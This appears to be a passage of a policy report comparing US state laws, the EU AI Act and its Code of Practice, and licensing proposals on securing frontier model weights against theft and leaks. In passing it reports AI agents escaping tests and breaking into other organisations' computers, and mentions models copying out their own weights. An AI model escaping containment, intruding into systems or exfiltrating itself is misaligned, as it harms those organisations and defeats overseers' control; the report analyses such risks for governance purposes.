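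In June 2026 the administration restricted non-US users' access to two of Anthropic's models. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the decision a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal. Limiting who may use a service doesn't require the company to protect the model's weights any better.

California came closest to the development licence that Anderljung and colleagues had proposed. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed reasonable protections against unauthorised access, including by "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and patient attackers such as state-backed hackers. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. The bill did not require official approval for training,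 so it did not create a licence, but its security duty would have started as early as the one in the proposed licence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, whatever their use, and might give the public a false sense of security.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which sets no standard of protection. It applies in full to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework describing, among other things, how they secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

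SB 53 gives some legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. When Anthropic dropped sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covers in May 2025, it was free to do so. It could still make that change under SB 53, but it would have to publish the new version with its reasons, and the state could sue if it broke any promise that remained. But a company that promises little can easily comply. A $1 million penalty is also less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to be covered.

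California's incident-reporting rules would not cover the kind of theft that worries governments most. Developers must report the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an intelligence service copied a model and kept the theft secret, the developer could discover it and have no duty under that heading to tell the state. Representative Khanna's question about how often hostile actors have tried to obtain the weights would therefore remain unanswered.

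New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after amendments in 2026, largely follows California's approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Developers must also register, which identifies them to the state but doesn't approve any model. Illinois's SB 315 doesn't license developers either, but it provides for audits from 2028, so an outsider would have to examine a company's practices as well as its published description of them.

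| Measure | Does it license anyone? | Duty concerning weights | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, revoked January 2025 | No | Report how the company protects them | Reports to the government |
| US export control, January to May 2025 | Yes, to send closed weights to most countries | Get permission before sending them | Export enforcement |
| California SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | No | Reasonable protection before training starts | Yearly outside audits |
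| California SB 53, 2025 | No | Publish and follow the company's own practices | Lawsuits by the attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | No, but developers register | Much like California's | A state office and lawsuits |
| EU AI Act, enforced from August 2026 | No | "Adequate" protection | Information requests, model evaluations and fines |

### "Adequate" protection in Europe

The European Union's AI Act comes closer than any American law in force to imposing a general duty to guard weights. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. By default, this class includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Recital 115, which helps courts interpret the Act but creates no duty by itself, lists dangers this protection should take into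 account, including accidental leakage, unauthorised releases and model theft. It suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. The Act therefore treats a leak like LLaMA's and a break-in by spies as parts of one security problem, as Anderljung and colleagues had.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that a company with inadequate safeguards can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

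Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice in 2025 to explain what "adequate" might mean. Signing is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises the signatories' commitment as protecting a model against unauthorised release, access or theft throughout its life cycle.

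Under the Code, each company sets a "security goal" that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders. An appendix lists measures for meeting the goal. For example, the company should keep a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the files and watch for copying to devices it doesn't manage. It should also guard against models copying out their own weights. A company can replace most of the listed measures with others that achieve the same objective.

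The Code is more specific than the Act, but a company can still set a goal that leaves out a determined attack by China if it can argue that it shouldn't expect one. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard has a similar exclusion. The Code's reporting rules are stricter than California's. A signatory that learns of a serious breach involving its model, such as the theft of weights, should send the Commission a first report within five days, even if nobody has been hurt.

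### When the duty to guard weights ends

The Code's security commitment has two limits that tie protection against theft to what is already public. A signatory has to protect a model only until the public can download its weights or the company has securely deleted them. A model is also exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download.

Suppose a company finishes model A in January and keeps the weights on its own servers. In August a competitor publishes the weights of model B, which is better at everything. The commitment no longer covers model A, although nobody has stolen or published it, because a thief could download something better for free. If the company is by then training model C, which is more capable than B, it has to protect C. Open models are about four months behind closed ones, so each model needs protection only while it is ahead of the open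 ones.

This uses marginal risk, which critics cited against restrictions on open models, to limit security duties. The American export control had similarly left out both published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best published one. Under either rule, a Chinese company that publishes a strong model can relieve an American company of its duties for a weaker one.

Both limits depend on whether the public can download the weights, regardless of who put them online. Read literally, they would end the duty to guard a model once it leaked through a torrent, as LLaMA did, and could exempt other companies' weaker models too. The developer might still have broken the commitment by allowing the leak. A secret theft by an intelligence service would trigger neither limit, because the public still couldn't download the weights and the developer would still need to keep other thieves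 out.

The comparison between models will be hard to apply because a closed model might be worse than the best open one at programming but better at designing viruses. A company could average the test scores and call its closed model inferior. For security purposes, the only safe reading is that the open model must match the closed one in every dangerous ability, because a thief could want the closed model for designing viruses even if its average score is lower.

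A law that punished careless storage of model weights but ignored their publication would encourage companies to choose the more dangerous option, publishing. If two companies had equally dangerous models, the one that kept its weights private would have to pay for strong defences and risk a fine if they were poor, while the one that published would avoid both because it had nothing left to guard.

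The two rules are compatible if another rule governs the decision to publish. Guarding a model then lets the developer test it before making that decision. European law has such a rule. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks, and an open licence does not exempt them, as Arab48 explains. The developer must get this judgement right before it publishes. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* points out that thousands of versions without safeguards already circulate.

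California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it secures its model weights. The developer can still publish them if its own framework allows, and no official can stop it. Anthropic has proposed giving the US government the power to block publication. It also wants Congress not to override state safety laws unless federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal.

### The Commission's questions

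The Commission sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its new powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, gives the date as 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. More than 30 companies received requests about safety and security, copyright, or both. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. According to Mondaq, the security questions covered physical, human and AI-related risks, and a company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer can face the same maximum fine as one with poor safeguards.

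The requests followed a summer in which AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' computers. No outsider stole weights, but the incidents raised the question of what the law covers while a model is still in the laboratory.

All the companies replied. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reported that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, which had affected Europe and which models were involved. It also asked how the companies had since changed their security practices, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that Brussels had learned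 of some incidents from the press and that companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. She said formal investigations were possible. When Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* described the dispute in October, the Commission had found no breach and punished nobody.

Euronews (2026) reported in July that companies dispute whether the Act applies before a model goes on the market. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before launch, but not tests in real-world conditions. According to Hardwareluxx, specialists therefore doubt that it covers the summer's incidents, while a Commission official argues that it can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the European market.

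This dispute matters even more for theft. If thieves copied a model from a server in California during training, the model might have no effect in Europe until somebody used it there. On the companies' reading, European law would then leave weights unprotected in the same period that a deployment licence misses. A model its developer decides never to launch, such as OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, might stay outside the Act permanently.

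Some good arguments support the Commission's position. Recital 115 refers to protection throughout a model's life cycle. The Commission also notes that companies must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so at least one duty can begin before launch. Signatories to the Code have accepted a security commitment that covers development, but they signed voluntarily, and no court has yet decided how far the Act's own requirements extend.

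### General principles and detailed rules

"Adequate" is a vague word for a law that can cost a company hundreds of millions of euros. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) consider when such vagueness is justified. They contrast principles, such as requiring frontier systems to be safe and secure, with rules, such as requiring a particular testing protocol. Rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but cost more to enforce.

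A rule might require two people to approve access to the weights, which an inspector could check from the access logs. But a company could obey the rule and still have careless approvers or flawed approval software. A duty to provide adequate protection would cover both failures, though the regulator would have to prove that the protection was inadequate.

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and outside experts closely watch how developers apply them, and urgently building up regulators' abilities. They say rules should become more common as knowledge improves. They base this on assumptions including that safety practices are immature, that developers are best placed to improve them, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They want close supervision because they also assume that developers'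 incentives differ from the public's.

The assumption that practices are immature is true of only part of weight security. Multifactor login and encryption are decades old, and a law could require them. Limits on outgoing data are still experimental, and RAND's experts disagreed about whether they worked. Schuett and colleagues accept that some requirements could be rules from the start. A sensible law would probably set rules for the basic measures and cover defences against state attackers with a principle for now.

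Their approach needs a capable regulator, but they assume that regulators have limited expertise. The EU's unit for evaluating models, for example, had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. These people also have to judge biological risks, cyber risks and risks of losing control of a model, while the companies they supervise employ specialists in each.

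### Approval before training

Two American proposals from 2024 kept the licence, which would have avoided the problem of acting too late. *Certified Safe* would have a developer first give the regulator the model's details, a training timetable and a forecast of how the model's abilities will grow. The regulator would then check security, authorise the training and monitor the run. Meanwhile, the developer and regulator would agree on the tests the model must pass before deployment.

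*Certified Safe* bases much of its case on the history of drugs. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine containing a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Inspectors tracked down the remaining 234 gallons, and the next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Inspectors can't collect copied files this way, so the argument for checking first is stronger for weights than it was for medicine.

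In *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), Smith, a policy analyst at RAND, suggested that data centres, training and deployment could each need a licence. The conditions could include secure facilities, limits on access, a programme to detect insider threats and hardware protection for the weights. He also described a cheaper option, in which only deployment needs a licence but the regulator refuses it if the company trained the model insecurely.

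A company that planned to sell its model would then have a strong reason to guard it from the start, but a company that planned to use its model only internally would not. If someone stole the weights during training, refusing the licence would punish the developer without getting the weights back.

### Checking security

A regulator can read a company's security policy quickly, but finding out whether employees follow it takes much longer. Testing the model doesn't help much, because its answers don't show who can copy its weights. The EU's powers over general-purpose models mostly involve reviewing documents and evaluating models. Mondaq mentions inspecting a company's premises and interviewing its staff only in connection with AI systems, the products built on models. The Commission might be able to inspect OpenAI over ChatGPT, but it is unclear whether it could use that visit to examine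 how OpenAI stores an unreleased model.

In an open letter that Uuk describes, campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to be able to verify claims such as those about computing use and test results. Security claims are harder to verify than either of these because a break-in may leave no trace, whereas a test can be repeated.

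One practical check would be to hire skilled testers to steal a dummy file as large as the real weights. Suppose the defences would in fact let such a team through one time in five. The chance that ten independent attempts all fail is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%,

so ten failures would be encouraging but not conclusive. After 30 failures the figure is about 0.1%. The test is informative only about attackers no better than the testers, and no auditor can hire the equivalent of a top-priority Chinese operation. Audits could therefore support a claim that a company can stop criminals, and perhaps industrial spies, much better than a claim that it can stop the most capable states.

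Employees are another source of evidence, since they know which rules people ignore. *Certified Safe* recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers, and the EU's AI Office has launched a tool for them, according to Mätzler. If a company were less open than Anthropic, which admitted to "exceptions and bypasses" in 2025, whistleblowers would be an easy way for regulators to learn about similar problems.

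Companies may also show more to evaluators who cannot punish them. Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic preferred to have the UK's AI Security Institute evaluate their models because it has no regulatory power. The British government probably learns more from voluntary evaluations than it would from a hostile inspection, but the companies can stop cooperating at any time.

### Secrets that officials would hold

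Detailed public descriptions of security would help attackers. If a company announced that it checked outgoing data once an hour, a thief would know to finish between checks. The usual answer is to tell the public less than the regulator. SB 53 lets companies remove details from published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, and Anthropic's 2026 proposal has a similar division. Under either arrangement, the public has to trust the agency that sees the details, which is reasonable only if the agency can understand them.

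The agency's own files also become valuable, as Anderljung and colleagues warned. *Certified Safe* says that a regulator needs good security for its information and staff before it starts approving models. The regulator could also avoid holding some of the material by having inspectors read documents such as network diagrams at the developer's office and take away only their conclusions.

Much the same applies to outside evaluators. European law expects developers of very capable models to use them, and Mistral's leak in 2024 came through a party with early access. But evaluators seldom need a copy of the weights. Most tests work through an API, and those that examine the model's internal workings can be run on the developer's machines, as Fist and his co-authors recommended. Security auditors need even less access, because they can inspect the protections without handling the weights. Every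 extra person with access still adds some risk, but careful arrangements can keep it small compared with the risk from the hundreds of employees and contractors already inside the company.

### Who pays for it

Strong security has large fixed costs. If a programme able to stop criminal groups cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), a company that spends $1 billion a year would pay 2% of its budget, and a start-up that spends $50 million would pay 40%. A strict duty on both could drive out the start-up, an outcome Howard and others feared from licensing.

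Legislators have mostly dealt with this through financial thresholds, based on revenue in SB 53 and on training cost in SB 1047. Like the thresholds in Anthropic's proposal, these can leave a dangerous model without legal protection. That risk was smaller when only rich companies could build a frontier model. If a start-up can now get close to the frontier by training on the answers of a larger company's model, its revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its weights are.

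The Code's exemption for models weaker than a downloadable one is better targeted. Most small developers' models are weaker than the best open model, so the exemption frees them from the security commitment without leaving unusually dangerous models unprotected. A small company with a stronger model has to protect its weights, but it can rent space in a data centre that already has strong defences. It would still have to control its own staff's access, which should be much cheaper with 20 employees than with thousands.
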